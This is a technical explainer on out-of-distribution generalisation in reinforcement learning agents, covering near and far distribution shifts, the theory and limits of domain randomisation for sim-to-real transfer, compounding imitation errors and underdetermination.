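# Out-of-distribution generalisation in agents: near and far shifts, and the limits of domain randomisation

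## Near and far shifts: what can differ between training and use

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a trained system to keep working under conditions that its training did not contain. It matters for agents, which are systems that act, observe the result and act again, because developers often train an agent in one place and use it in another. For example, a robot may practise in a simulator, where a fall does no damage, and then have to work on a real floor. How much of its skill carries over depends on what differs between the two places, and these differences can be of very different kinds.

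In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, for example, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a controller entirely in simulation to make a seven-jointed robot arm push a puck to a target on a table. The simulator randomised 95 parameters and redrew most of them at the start of every attempt. One, the puck's friction, ranged from 0.1 to 5. The real arm then ran the controller with no further training.

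Four examples show how use can differ from training. If the real puck has a friction of 2, training almost certainly never contained that exact value, but it contained plenty of values on either side. This is a *new draw*, a condition the agent has not met but from the same ranges it trained on. A friction of 8 is an *out-of-range value*, because friction varied in training but never that far. The third example is hypothetical, because the real arm used a motion-capture system to track the puck. If it had used a camera instead, and the simulated camera had stayed in one spot throughout training, moving the real camera by a hand's width would change an *unvaried factor*, something that training held constant. Folding a cloth would be a *new task family*, because it has a different goal and cloth bends, so different physics matters.

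We can call a shift *near* if it involves new draws from the training distribution or values modestly outside the training range, and *far* if it changes a factor that training never varied or introduces a new family of tasks.

Whether a change is a near or far shift depends on the training as much as on the world. Peng and colleagues also trained a policy with the puck's friction held fixed in the simulator. Its success rate on the real arm was 0.48 over 27 trials, compared with 0.89 over 28 trials for the policy trained on the full range. The table and puck were the same in both cases, but friction was an unvaried factor in the first policy's training. The trials are few, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

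### Policies, returns and families of tasks

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. It is written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task. In the arm's training, each episode has 100 decisions and lasts about four seconds. After each decision the environment returns a number called the *reward*, which for the arm is 0 if the puck is within seven centimetres of the target and −1 if it is not. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, often with later rewards discounted. If the puck is out of range for the first 60 decisions and within range for the rest, the undiscounted return is −60. *Reinforcement learning* trains the policy by trial and error to maximise the expected return. *Imitation learning*, the main alternative, trains the policy to copy an expert's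 recorded actions.

Researchers usually model a single task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how the state changes, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. To describe many related tasks at once, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a variable c, the context, which can be a level number in a game or a list of physical parameters. The context stays constant within an episode and may change between episodes. Each context defines one ordinary task, and a researcher picks one set of contexts for training and another for testing.

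A *task family*, as used here to separate near from far shifts, is such a collection in which the type of goal, the interface and the rules stay the same and only the values of some factors differ. The formal model is looser about goals because it lets the context change the reward, so an analyst could put pushing and folding into one collection and call the cloth an extreme context. It is stricter about the interface because it fixes the set of actions, so an agent that must use new controls falls outside the model. The line between an unvaried factor and a new task family therefore depends partly on how the analyst describes the tasks.

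*Zero-shot transfer* means using a policy under the test conditions without training it further there. Kirk and colleagues' definition still allows the policy to adjust its behaviour using what has happened so far in the episode. The pushing controller did this with a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of past states and actions. From that summary, the controller could estimate how the puck was sliding. This is *test-time adaptation*, even though the network's weights don't change.

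Researchers often report the *generalisation gap*, which is performance on the training conditions minus performance on the test conditions. The pushing controller's gap looks tiny (0.91 in simulation against 0.89 on the real arm), but the real trials ran for twice as many steps as the training episodes, which may have raised the real-arm score. A small gap also doesn't show that a policy is skilled, because one that acts at random will usually have a gap of zero, as Kirk and colleagues point out.

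### What domain randomisation maximises

*Domain randomisation* is training in a simulator whose factors change at random, usually with each episode, so that one policy has to work across all the draws. The objective that Peng and colleagues use can be written in two parts:

$$V(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho_\mu}\big[V(\pi,\mu)\big]$$

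The reward for taking action a_t in state s_t at step t is r(s_t, a_t), and the return is the sum of these rewards over the T steps of an episode. A trajectory τ is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average, so V(π, μ) is the average return over the trajectories that policy π produces when the simulator has parameters μ, which serve as the context. J(π) is the average of V(π, μ) over values of μ drawn from ρ_μ, a distribution the designer chooses. Training searches for the policy π with the highest J(π).

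The choice of ρ_μ involves more than the end points of a range. Peng and colleagues drew friction on a logarithmic scale, so half of the draws between 0.1 and 5 fell below about 0.71. With uniform draws only about an eighth would have. (Some algorithms choose or adjust the distribution automatically.)

J is also an average, so a policy can score well on it and still fail every time on some of the draws. Suppose one policy succeeds 95% of the time on nine-tenths of the draws and never on the remaining tenth, while another succeeds 80% of the time on every draw. The first has the higher average, 85.5% against 80%, but it is useless if the real table resembles the draws on which it always fails.

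J does not include conditions outside ρ_μ, so training exerts no direct pressure on how the policy behaves at a friction of 8, or with the camera moved. The method relies on a hope that Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) expressed for images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, that with enough variety in the simulator, reality may look like one more variation. They trained an object detector on simulated pictures with random, deliberately unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, explicitly assume that the real environment is one of the simulator's set. Under that assumption, moving from simulator to reality amounts to a new draw from the set. If the assumption is false, the real system differs from every training environment in at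 least one respect, and averaging over those environments gives no reason to expect the policy to succeed.

### No agreed scale of distance

The literature has no agreed measure of how near or far a shift is. Differences in raw parameter values don't work, because equal differences can have very different effects. Lowering friction from 0.1 to 0.05 halves it, while raising it from 5 to 5.05 makes almost no difference, even though both change it by 0.05. There is also no obvious way to compare a change in friction with a ten-centimetre camera move.

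Researchers have only partial ways to distinguish near shifts from far ones. The most common is to check whether test contexts fall inside or outside the training range. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "interpolation" when all test contexts fall inside this range and "extrapolation" when all fall outside it. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses a more local notion. It replaces the transition and reward functions with linear approximations around a training context, then uses these to estimate data for nearby contexts. A context is "near" in this sense if the approximations are accurate there, which depends on how sharply the functions curve in that environment.

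The inside-or-outside test does not clearly classify new combinations of familiar values. Kirk and colleagues give an example with friction and gravity. In training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. At test, both are 0.5. If each factor is checked separately, this is a new draw under the four kinds above, but it is plainly harder than an ordinary new draw because the policy never had to cope with both changes together.

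Kirk and colleagues offer a rough ranking of difficulty. Interpolating within the trained range of a factor with a natural order, such as friction or the number of objects, is probably easiest. Unfamiliar combinations of familiar values of an unordered factor, such as texture, come next. Values outside the trained range of an ordered factor are harder still, and new values of an unordered factor are hardest. A test also becomes harder as more factors go out of range at once, and easier as the training range widens. The ranking is only partial, so it cannot be used to tell whether one large change in friction is worse than small changes in five other factors.

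### Five places where a shift can enter

How far a condition has moved is one question, and which part of the system moved is another. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, answer the second by taking a single step of interaction apart. The environment is in state s, the agent receives an observation o, an action a follows, the environment moves to a new state s′, and a reward r results. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

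$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

On this account, a shift is a change in the mechanism behind at least one factor. The state factor counts as a source of shift only at the start of an episode, because the dynamics produce every later state.

| Where the shift enters | Factor | Example for the pushing arm |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | p(s) at the start | The puck starts in a corner that training never used |
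| Observation | p(o given s) | Someone moves the camera |
| Policy implementation | p(a given s, o) | The same network runs at lower numerical precision |
| Dynamics | p(s′ given s, a) | The puck slides farther for the same push |
| Reward | p(r given s, a, s′) | The target tolerance shrinks from seven centimetres to two |

The third row covers only changes in how hardware or software computes the action, such as rounding the network's numbers to save memory. It excludes faults in carrying the action out, and Wibowo and colleagues count noise added after the policy has chosen an action as a change in the dynamics. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) instead treats actuation as a separate part of the control loop, between the controller and the physical dynamics. A worn motor that delivers less force than the controller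 commands belongs there. This division is probably more useful to roboticists. The paper also separates noise, which changes at every time step, from lasting differences such as a heavier object, and a policy may handle one but not the other.

Robustness in one row does not establish robustness in another, and the objective J shows why. When an arm trains with many frictions, the same push produces many different slides, so a policy that assumes one slide loses return. If the camera never moves during training, each puck position always appears at the same place in the image. A policy that reads position directly from the pixels then loses no return, so optimising J does not correct it. When the camera does move, the policy aims at the wrong spot, even if it handles slippery pucks well. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published benchmark scores and found that no single method held up best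 under every change, which fits this explanation. They conclude that a claim of robustness should name the components and changes it is based on. They add that a benchmark's "easy" and "hard" labels give no common measure of shift, and that equal amounts of noise in two components need not be equally severe.

Changes to two mechanisms can even hide each other. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent begins 70% of episodes on the left and has an accurate camera. After the change, it begins only 30% of episodes there, and the camera shows a mirror image. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so it cannot detect the changes from its observations alone, at least until it moves and the picture goes the wrong way. This limits what test-time adaptation can achieve before the agent acts.

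### Small errors that grow

An agent's errors can also take it outside its training conditions even when the environment has not changed, because its actions affect what it sees next.

The effect is clearest in imitation learning, where the training data contain the states that the expert visited. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the problem of *compounding errors*, in which a small error moves the robot into a state that is rare in the demonstrations, the policy does worse there, and the next error is larger.

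Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each step of an episode of H steps and, pessimistically, never recovers from its first error. An error at step t spoils the remaining H − t steps, so the expected loss is about εH²/2. If ε is 0.001 and H is 100, the policy loses about 5 steps per episode on average. Doubling the episode length to 200 raises the loss to nearly 20 steps. If the policy could recover immediately from each error, it would lose an average of 0.1 steps in the shorter episode and 0.2 in the longer one.

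*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, error growth with the square of H is unavoidable, even if the learner can interact with the environment while an expert is available. The learner doesn't know what the expert would do in a state it never visited during learning, or what its own actions would cause there. Continuous actions, such as joint angles, can make the error grow faster. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which error grows exponentially with H. Its bound contains a factor of 17/16 for nearly every step, which multiplies to about 380 over 98 steps, before applying a constant and a ceiling. These are deliberately constructed worst cases and give little indication of how often real tasks behave this way.

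Compounding errors can turn a near shift into a far one. A puck that slides one centimetre too far starts as a near shift, but if the policy has never had to fetch a puck back from beyond the target, it may have no useful response to the states that follow. This depends on whether training included recovery. In reinforcement learning the agent trains on the results of its own actions, including its mistakes, and the controller of Peng and colleagues did learn to correct an overshooting puck. Imitation learning can include recovery through DAgger, a method that runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in the states the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* tests a variant of this method.

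### Distance depends on what the agent has already learned

The word "training" is another complication. The training conditions are easy to list for a small network that has only pushed simulated pucks, and they do not include cloth. Kirk and colleagues are describing this sort of agent when they say it is unreasonable to expect a policy trained from scratch on a single level of the dungeon game NetHack to cope with dissimilar levels, where it may meet creatures and objects it has never experienced. They do not regard such generalisation as impossible, but they think it requires more than standard reinforcement learning: prior knowledge from related environments, built-in assumptions about the variation, or adaptation during use.

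A model pretrained on text and images from the internet has very likely seen descriptions of folding laundry and photographs of tables from many angles. A request that is a new task family for the puck-pusher may therefore be closer to a new combination of familiar things for this model. How much closer is uncertain and probably differs between parts of the task. Reading about towels teaches the model the goal and the order of the folds, but much less about the fine control of force that the fingers need.

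The same test can therefore be a far shift for one agent and a near shift for another. With a pretrained model, it may be impossible to tell which, because nobody has a usable list of what its pretraining contained. A task that is absent from the last stage of training may still have appeared in an earlier one.

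## What the proofs say domain randomisation can guarantee

Chen and colleagues assume that the real system is one of the training simulators, so their theorems all concern new draws from that set. The simulators share states, actions and rewards, and differ only in their dynamics. Nobody knows which simulator matches the real system. Each training episode uses one simulator, picked with equal probability, and the agent has to act without knowing which one it got.

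Chen and colleagues also suppose that training works perfectly and returns the policy with the highest average return J, chosen from all policies, including those with memory. Any loss that remains then comes from the method and not from a poor optimiser. They measure this loss by the *sim-to-real gap*:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\mu^*)-V(\pi,\mu^*)$$

Here μ* stands for the parameters of the real system. The gap compares the policy with a specialist policy given μ* from the start, whereas the generalisation gap compares a policy with its own score in training. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap over an episode of H steps cannot exceed H. If the gap grows more slowly than H, the average loss per step relative to the specialist shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer, but if it grows in proportion to H, that average stays the same.

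### A guessing game

An invented example shows why memory matters. A hidden number θ stays fixed for the whole episode, and in training it is drawn uniformly from 5 − w to 5 + w. The agent picks a number a, sees the error e = a − θ and incurs a loss of e².

An agent without memory can't use the errors it sees, so it needs one guess that does well on average. The best guess is 5, and the expected loss per try is the variance of θ, which is w²/3, or 0.33 for w = 1 and 5.33 for w = 4. Wider randomisation worsens performance because a single guess has to serve systems that differ more.

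This increase in loss is an average over the family. If the real θ is 5.5, the agent loses 0.25 per try at either width, because its guess is 5 in both cases. Widening the range more on one side than the other can raise the loss on a particular real system, because it moves the best guess. If the range grows from 4–6 to 4–12, the best guess moves from 5 to 8, and the loss at θ = 5.5 rises from 0.25 to 6.25.

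An agent with memory can also guess 5 first, but it can then guess a − e, which equals θ exactly. Over 100 tries with w = 4, its total expected loss is 5.33, against 533 for the agent without memory. The loss without memory grows in proportion to the length of the episode, while the agent with memory has a loss only on its first guess, from which it learns which system it is in.

### How the gap grows with the length of the episode

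The game is easy because one error reveals θ. In most control problems the evidence is noisy, and the agent may have to go somewhere to collect it. Chen and colleagues construct a policy that collects this evidence and uses it to eliminate simulators from the set. The policy takes two simulators, finds the state and action where their predictions differ most, and returns there until it has enough observations to discard the less likely one. It repeats this until one simulator is left, then follows the best policy for that simulator. If every two simulators differ by at least δ at some state and action, the number of steps this search takes hardly depends on H, so a longer episode adds very little to the loss.

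Some simulators may be almost identical, for example with frictions of 2.00 and 2.01. No reasonable number of observations will separate them, but confusing them causes little loss per step. If that loss is c, telling them apart takes roughly 1/c² observations, so the total loss is about 1/c, or cH if the episode ends first, where H is its length in steps. The worst case is c = 1/√H, where the total loss is about √H, or about 100 for an episode of 10,000 steps. This is only a sketch. The actual proof uses a policy that always acts as if the real system were the most favourable simulator it has not yet ruled out.

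The table gives the resulting bounds on the gap, up to a constant factor.

| Condition on the simulators | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| M simulators, every two differing by at least δ somewhere | D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ |
| M simulators, some perhaps almost identical | D √(M³ H log(MH)) |
| Infinitely many, with returns that change smoothly near the real system | D √(d H log(HN)) / q + Lε |

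S is the number of states. D is an upper limit on the expected time the agent needs to get from any state to any other by the quickest route. In the last row, d and N describe how complex the set of simulators is, q is the chance that a randomly drawn simulator is within distance ε of the real system, and L is an upper limit on how fast the policy's return changes with that distance.

If we ignore M, S and δ inside the logarithms, lengthening the episode from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the bound for clearly different simulators by about 8 and the bound for nearly identical ones by about 45. It would multiply a gap proportional to H by 1,000. Chen and colleagues also prove that the square root is unavoidable in general. For any policy, with or without memory, there is some set of M simulators and some choice of the real one for which the gap is at least of order √(DMH).

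The bounds describe how loss grows, but they are far too loose to certify a particular robot. With 10 simulators, D set to 10 and an assumed hidden constant of 1, the bound for nearly identical simulators falls below H, the worst possible loss, only when the episode exceeds about 1.7 million steps. The puck-pushing arm of Peng and colleagues makes 25 decisions per second, so an episode that long would take more than 18 hours, whereas its training episodes last four seconds.

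Memory also helps only if the agent can recover from what it does before it knows which system it is in. Chen and colleagues show that without a limit on D, the gap can be proportional to H. Their counterexample is like a row of doors where only one leads to reward, and which one depends on the system. The agent has to go through a door before it sees anything that distinguishes the systems, and it cannot come back. With ten doors, it chooses wrongly nine times out of ten and earns nothing for the rest of the episode. A robot that learns how fragile an object is by breaking it would be in a similar position.

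### The price of a wide range

Part of the dependence on M comes from averaging. Suppose some policy loses at most 5 points in each of 100 simulators. Domain randomisation returns a policy with at least as high an average score, so its losses over the 100 simulators add up to at most 500 points. But this argument doesn't rule out all 500 falling on one simulator, and that one could be the real system.

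Chen and colleagues construct a similar case with two actions. The familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The other gives less than 0.25 in every simulator except one, where it gives 1. For an episode of 100 steps, they use 405 simulators. Trying the second action once loses more than 0.25 in each of 404 simulators, or more than 101 in total, and can gain at most 50 in the remaining one. The policy with the best average therefore never tries it. If the exceptional simulator is the real system, the agent gets 50 when it could have got 100, and the gap grows in proportion to the episode length H. Memory doesn't help, because the policy never collects the evidence it would need to remember.

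When a parameter such as friction can take any value in a range, the set of simulators is infinite, and the bound uses q in place of M. Its main term divides by q, the share of draws that land close to the real system. Doubling the range of one uniformly drawn parameter roughly halves that share, if the real value stays inside the range. Doubling five independent ranges divides the share by about 32, so the main term becomes about 32 times as large. Randomising too widely therefore weakens the guarantee, though a trained policy may lose much less than the bound suggests. Making the range too narrow is probably the more serious mistake in theory, because the real system may then fall outside it, and the theorem would no longer apply.

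### Narrowing the range with real data

One way to reduce this cost is to measure the real system first. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a method that fits the distribution of simulator parameters to recordings from the real system before any policy training. It picks the distribution under which the recorded transitions are most likely. They prove that as the recordings accumulate, this distribution closes in on the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. (They also tighten the bound for clearly different simulators, so that the gap grows with M³ log(MH).)

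Their proof assumes that the real system belongs to the simulator family and that the recordings distinguish the true parameters from all others. The second assumption can fail if, for example, the arm never touches the puck in the recordings, because they then contain no information about the puck's friction, however many there are. The convergence result also applies only as the amount of data goes to infinity, so it doesn't establish how quickly the benefit arrives.

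*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) works out the speed for linear-quadratic control, a standard test problem. The next state is a linear function of the current state and control input, plus noise. The controller incurs a quadratic penalty for letting the state drift from zero and for using large inputs. The designer doesn't know the coefficients of the linear function, so she estimates them from N experiments with random inputs and draws a confidence ellipsoid around the estimate that very probably contains the true values.

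Fujinami and colleagues compare three ways to design a controller from this information. Certainty equivalence designs the controller as if the estimate were exact. Robust control minimises the worst excess cost over all systems in the confidence region, where excess cost is the cost above that of the best controller for each system. Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over a distribution of systems around the estimate. All three produce a controller without memory, because identification happens in the experiments, before the controller is used.

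If the distribution is uniform over the confidence region, and so narrows as data accumulate, the excess cost of domain randomisation falls as 1/N. Its leading term matches the best that any method can achieve from such data, up to a constant factor. Certainty equivalence matches it too. The bound again worsens as the distribution widens, because it contains a term that rises with the variance. A variance of zero would give the best bound when data are plentiful, but it would turn the method into certainty equivalence and remove any protection against a poor estimate. Fujinami and colleagues therefore made the distribution as wide as they could without slowing the 1/N rate.

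Their bound for robust control also falls as 1/N, but with a larger leading term. For domain randomisation, this term is the sum of contributions from the unknown coefficients, each of which depends on how uncertain the coefficient is and how much an error in it matters. For robust control, it is the largest contribution multiplied by the number of coefficients. If one of 18 coefficients contributes 1 and the others 0.1 each, the term is 2.7 for domain randomisation and 18 for robust control. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that robust control really is slower, but they have no lower bound to prove it.

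Robust control does better when data are scarce. Its *burn-in*, the number of experiments needed before the bound holds, can be much shorter. An example from the paper shows why. Without control, the state of a system grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, but the designer estimates 1.01. The certainty-equivalent controller subtracts 0.0424 times the state, which would stabilise the estimated system, but the real state still grows by 0.76% per step, without limit. A robust controller designed for a range that includes 1.05 applies a stronger correction and stabilises the real system.

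Domain randomisation ought to share some of this advantage, because a controller has an infinite average cost if it fails to stabilise any appreciable share of the sampled systems. In simulations of a system with three state variables, repeated with 500 random seeds, domain randomisation and robust control both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. Domain randomisation then converged faster than robust control. The theory doesn't yet explain why domain randomisation needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues can only prove a longer burn-in for domain randomisation than for certainty equivalence, because they can't rule out a controller that does well over most of a wide distribution but very badly near the true system.

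The theorem also holds only for very narrow distributions. For the system that grows by 1.05 per step, the general formula behind its width condition gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁻¹³, although Fujinami and colleagues show directly that one controller can stabilise every growth factor from 0.3 to 1.8. The result therefore supports modest randomisation around a good estimate, not the wide, hand-picked ranges that roboticists often use.

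### Close to reality and still unsafe

The results so far assume that the real system is in the set. If the system is just outside the set, it is often reasonable to expect nearly the same average return, but a small error can push a policy past a safety limit.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a small counterexample. The agent's expected discounted cost must not exceed a budget for unsafe events. From the starting state, the agent chooses between a bold action and a cautious one. Either action leads to one of two states, where the agent then stays for ever. One state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. In every simulator, the bold action leads to the rewarding, costly state with probability ½ + ε, and the cautious action leads there with probability ½. In the real system, both probabilities are higher by ε.

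Take ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, so that reaching the costly state adds 9 to the discounted cost. As and colleagues set the budget equal to the bold action's cost in simulation, 9 × 0.51 = 4.59. Training therefore picks the bold action, which earns more and stays within budget. In the real system, the bold action's cost is 9 × 0.52 = 4.68, which exceeds the budget. The cautious action's cost there would have been 4.59, which is within budget.

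The construction works for every positive ε up to 0.25, so no degree of closeness guarantees safety. But the violation shrinks with ε. It is 0.09 here, about 2% of the budget, and would be 0.009 for ε = 0.001. If the budget is a rough figure with some slack, exceeding it by 2% may not matter. The example shows that when more reward means more cost, an optimiser will use the whole budget and leave no safety margin, so any error in the wrong direction becomes a violation.

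Randomisation has no effect in this example, because all the simulators have the same transition probabilities. The probability that differs outside the simulators is an unvaried factor, although the change is tiny. Varying something else in the simulator would not have helped.

As and colleagues also prove a guarantee for real systems outside the set. The real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a penalty that grows with the distance between the simulated and real dynamics. This requires the expected future cost to change smoothly with the state. The penalty contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so with γ = 0.99 a small mismatch is multiplied by 99. A policy is safe on the real system if its average simulated cost plus the penalty stays within the budget, though it may earn less reward.

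Nobody can calculate the distance to the real dynamics without real data, so SPiDR, the method that gives the paper its name, estimates it from the simulators. It runs the same action in several randomly drawn simulators, measures how much the next states vary and adds a multiple of that variance to the cost. The policy then avoids situations in which the simulators' predictions vary widely. This is sensible if the variance is a good guide to the simulators' error. If they all predict the same wrong next state, the variance and the penalty are both zero. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the predictions always have some minimum spread and that the real dynamics are close to the simulators' average.

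The problem also occurs outside constructed examples. As and colleagues tested policies on a remote-controlled car (five trials) and a four-legged robot (ten trials). Plain domain randomisation met the safety limits in simulation but violated them on both machines, while the penalised version met them. The trials are few and can't show which unmodelled differences caused the violations.

### Factors that nobody put in the simulator

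*Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitation learning when the dynamics change, describes the purpose of domain randomisation as training broadly enough for the real world to fall within the training support. The guarantees for return and for excess cost assume that it does. Chen and colleagues' theorem for infinite sets also requires enough other simulators near the real one, which must still be a member of the set. Fujinami and colleagues require the real system to be linear and leave the case where it is not to future work. They also remark that robustness to a wrong model is a key explanation for the success of domain randomisation on robots. If so, the existing theory leaves out a large part of what makes the method useful in practice.

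A new task family is further out still, because the theorems assume that the states and actions stay the same.

The guessing game shows what can go wrong when the assumption fails. Suppose the agent has learned to correct its guess to a − e, which is exact for every θ in training. Then the sign of the control, which training did not vary, flips, so the error becomes e = −a − θ. Let θ be 5, the middle of the training range. The agent guesses 5 and sees an error of −10. Its learned correction gives 5 + 10 = 15, and the error becomes −20. If it corrects again, it guesses 35, and the error becomes −40. The right answer is −5, so each correction moves the agent further from it.

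The agent without memory also does badly here, but it stays at 5 and loses 100 on each try, while the agent with memory loses 100, then 400, then 1,600. The second agent's way of adapting is optimal inside the family but harmful outside it, because the agent treats every error as information about θ, the only thing that varied within the family.

An error of −10 was evidence that the agent was outside the family, because with w = 4, a first guess of 5 never produced an error larger than 4 in magnitude during training. But training never rewarded the agent for noticing this. If the designer had varied the sign as well, a first guess of 5 would give an error between −4 and 4 under one sign and between −14 and −6 under the other, so an agent with memory could tell which sign applied and get the next guess exactly right. The designer would have had to think of varying the sign beforehand, however.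 The theorems take the list of factors as given and provide no way to check whether it is complete.

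## Why theory expects unrelated tasks to be harder

In the guessing game, an agent that always corrects its guess to a − e earns the same return in training as one that first checks the sign of the control, so training does not select between them. This is an example of *underdetermination*, in which many policies fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Some of these policies may competently pursue the wrong goal after a shift.

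Suppose an agent faces ten new tasks, each with a choice between left and right that training did not settle. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists of correct answers. If all of them are equally likely, any learner expects 5 correct choices, the same as guessing, because "left" is correct for a given task in exactly half of the lists. Feedback doesn't help, because even after nine answers are known, two lists remain, one with "left" for the tenth task and one with "right".

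Now suppose the correct answer is the same for all ten tasks, either left or right with equal probability. An agent that knows this and gets feedback after each choice expects 9.5 correct answers, 0.5 from the first guess and 9 from the rest. Without feedback it still expects 5, because if it answers consistently, it is equally likely to get all ten or none. If it had already learned the correct answer in training, it would get all ten.

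The gain comes entirely from structure that the tasks share. Unrelated tasks may have no such structure, as when all 1,024 lists are equally likely, or the agent may fail to recognise it. If the answers alternate between left and right, an agent that repeats the last right answer gets 0.5 right on average, while one that looks for alternation gets 9.5. A new draw from a familiar task family usually shares a lot with the training tasks. A new task family may share less, or its different sensors and controls may make the shared structure harder to recognise.

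### No free lunch

The agent that repeats the last right answer averages 9.5 over the two constant lists, 0.5 over the two alternating ones and 5 over all 1,024. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a general result of this kind for algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem. If an algorithm does better than average on one class of problems, it does worse on others by enough to cancel the gain. Similar theorems for machine learning show that no single algorithm can solve every problem well without strong assumptions.

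The usual reply is that real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) makes this argument using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a piece of data. Almost all possible data sets are incompressible. Of all the ways to give 1,000 pictures one of two labels, fewer than one in a million come from a program more than 20 bits shorter than the list of labels. The data that people care about are usually much more compressible, and a preference for simple answers is enough to learn from them. The paper argues that neural networks have *inductive biases* (built-in preferences among the answers that fit the data) that suit such problems.

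This is a good answer to the general theorem, but it doesn't settle what happens when training holds a factor constant. Even if the world is full of structure, the training tasks can leave out structure the agent needs. In the guessing game, always correcting to a − e is simpler than checking the sign first, so a preference for simplicity would favour the policy that fails.

### Too few training environments

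Underdetermination can also hurt performance when the test tasks are new draws from the training distribution. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robotic zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or use a hand-drawn map that identifies the right enclosure unambiguously. The robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so standard reinforcement learning favours the map. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better by looking through the windows.

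The map contains everything the robot needs, so the task is fully observed in the usual sense. But the robot has seen too few zoos to read the map reliably, so the location of the otters is still partly hidden from it. Chen and colleagues' agent had a related problem because it didn't know which simulator it was in, but in that case the information was missing from its observations.

Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as an *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observed Markov decision process in which the hidden part comes from the agent's limited knowledge. After training, many environments remain compatible with what the agent has seen, and at test time it acts in one of them without knowing which. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return at test equals its expected return in the epistemic POMDP, assuming that the true environment comes from the same prior distribution that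 the agent's beliefs started from. That assumption may be roughly reasonable for new levels of a familiar game, but the right prior for a new task family is much less clear.

They also turned image classification into a task with repeated guesses. The agent sees a picture of a clothing item and guesses its label until it guesses correctly, losing one point for each wrong guess. On the training pictures, the best policy is to give each picture its correct label, so a standard algorithm learns to always give the same picture the same label. When that label is wrong for a new picture, the agent repeats it until the episode ends. Agents that guessed at random after an error, or worked through the labels in order of confidence, did just as well in training and better on new pictures.

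The difference can be large. Suppose the agent has narrowed a new picture down to three labels with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an episode allows 100 guesses. Repeating the most likely label loses 40 points on average, while trying the labels in order of probability loses 0.5. An agent without memory can't track which labels it has tried, but it can guess at random, which loses about 1.7 points on average if it picks each label with the best probability. This may explain why memory and randomness have often improved generalisation in experiments. However, the randomness has to match the agent's uncertainty, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding generic randomness can fail badly.

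Their method, LEEP, trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. They tested it with four policies and 200 training levels on four video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels automatically. On new levels, LEEP clearly beat a standard algorithm in three games and matched it in the fourth. They chose games in which earlier work had found a large generalisation gap, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. They also acknowledge that a handful of policies only crudely approximates the agent's uncertainty.

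### Environments that look similar

If one policy is best in every environment that remains possible, the agent loses no reward by not knowing which one it is in. Malik, Li and Ravikumar study how much work it takes to find such a policy in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (2021). Their environments share states and actions, and the test environments are again new draws. An episode has H steps, and its total reward is at most 1.

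It is natural to call two environments similar if their rewards and transition probabilities are close. Suppose that at every state and action the rewards differ by at most ξ_r and the transition probabilities by at most ξ_tr. A classical result, the Simulation Lemma, then limits how much the value of any policy can differ between the two:

$$|V_1(\pi)-V_2(\pi)|\le(\xi_r+\xi_{tr})H$$

When H = 100 and two environments have identical transitions and rewards that differ by at most 0.0001, the value differs by at most 0.01, so a policy that solves one environment nearly solves the other. If the rewards differ by 0.01, or 1/H, the bound rises to 1, which is the whole range of possible values, so the lemma guarantees nothing.

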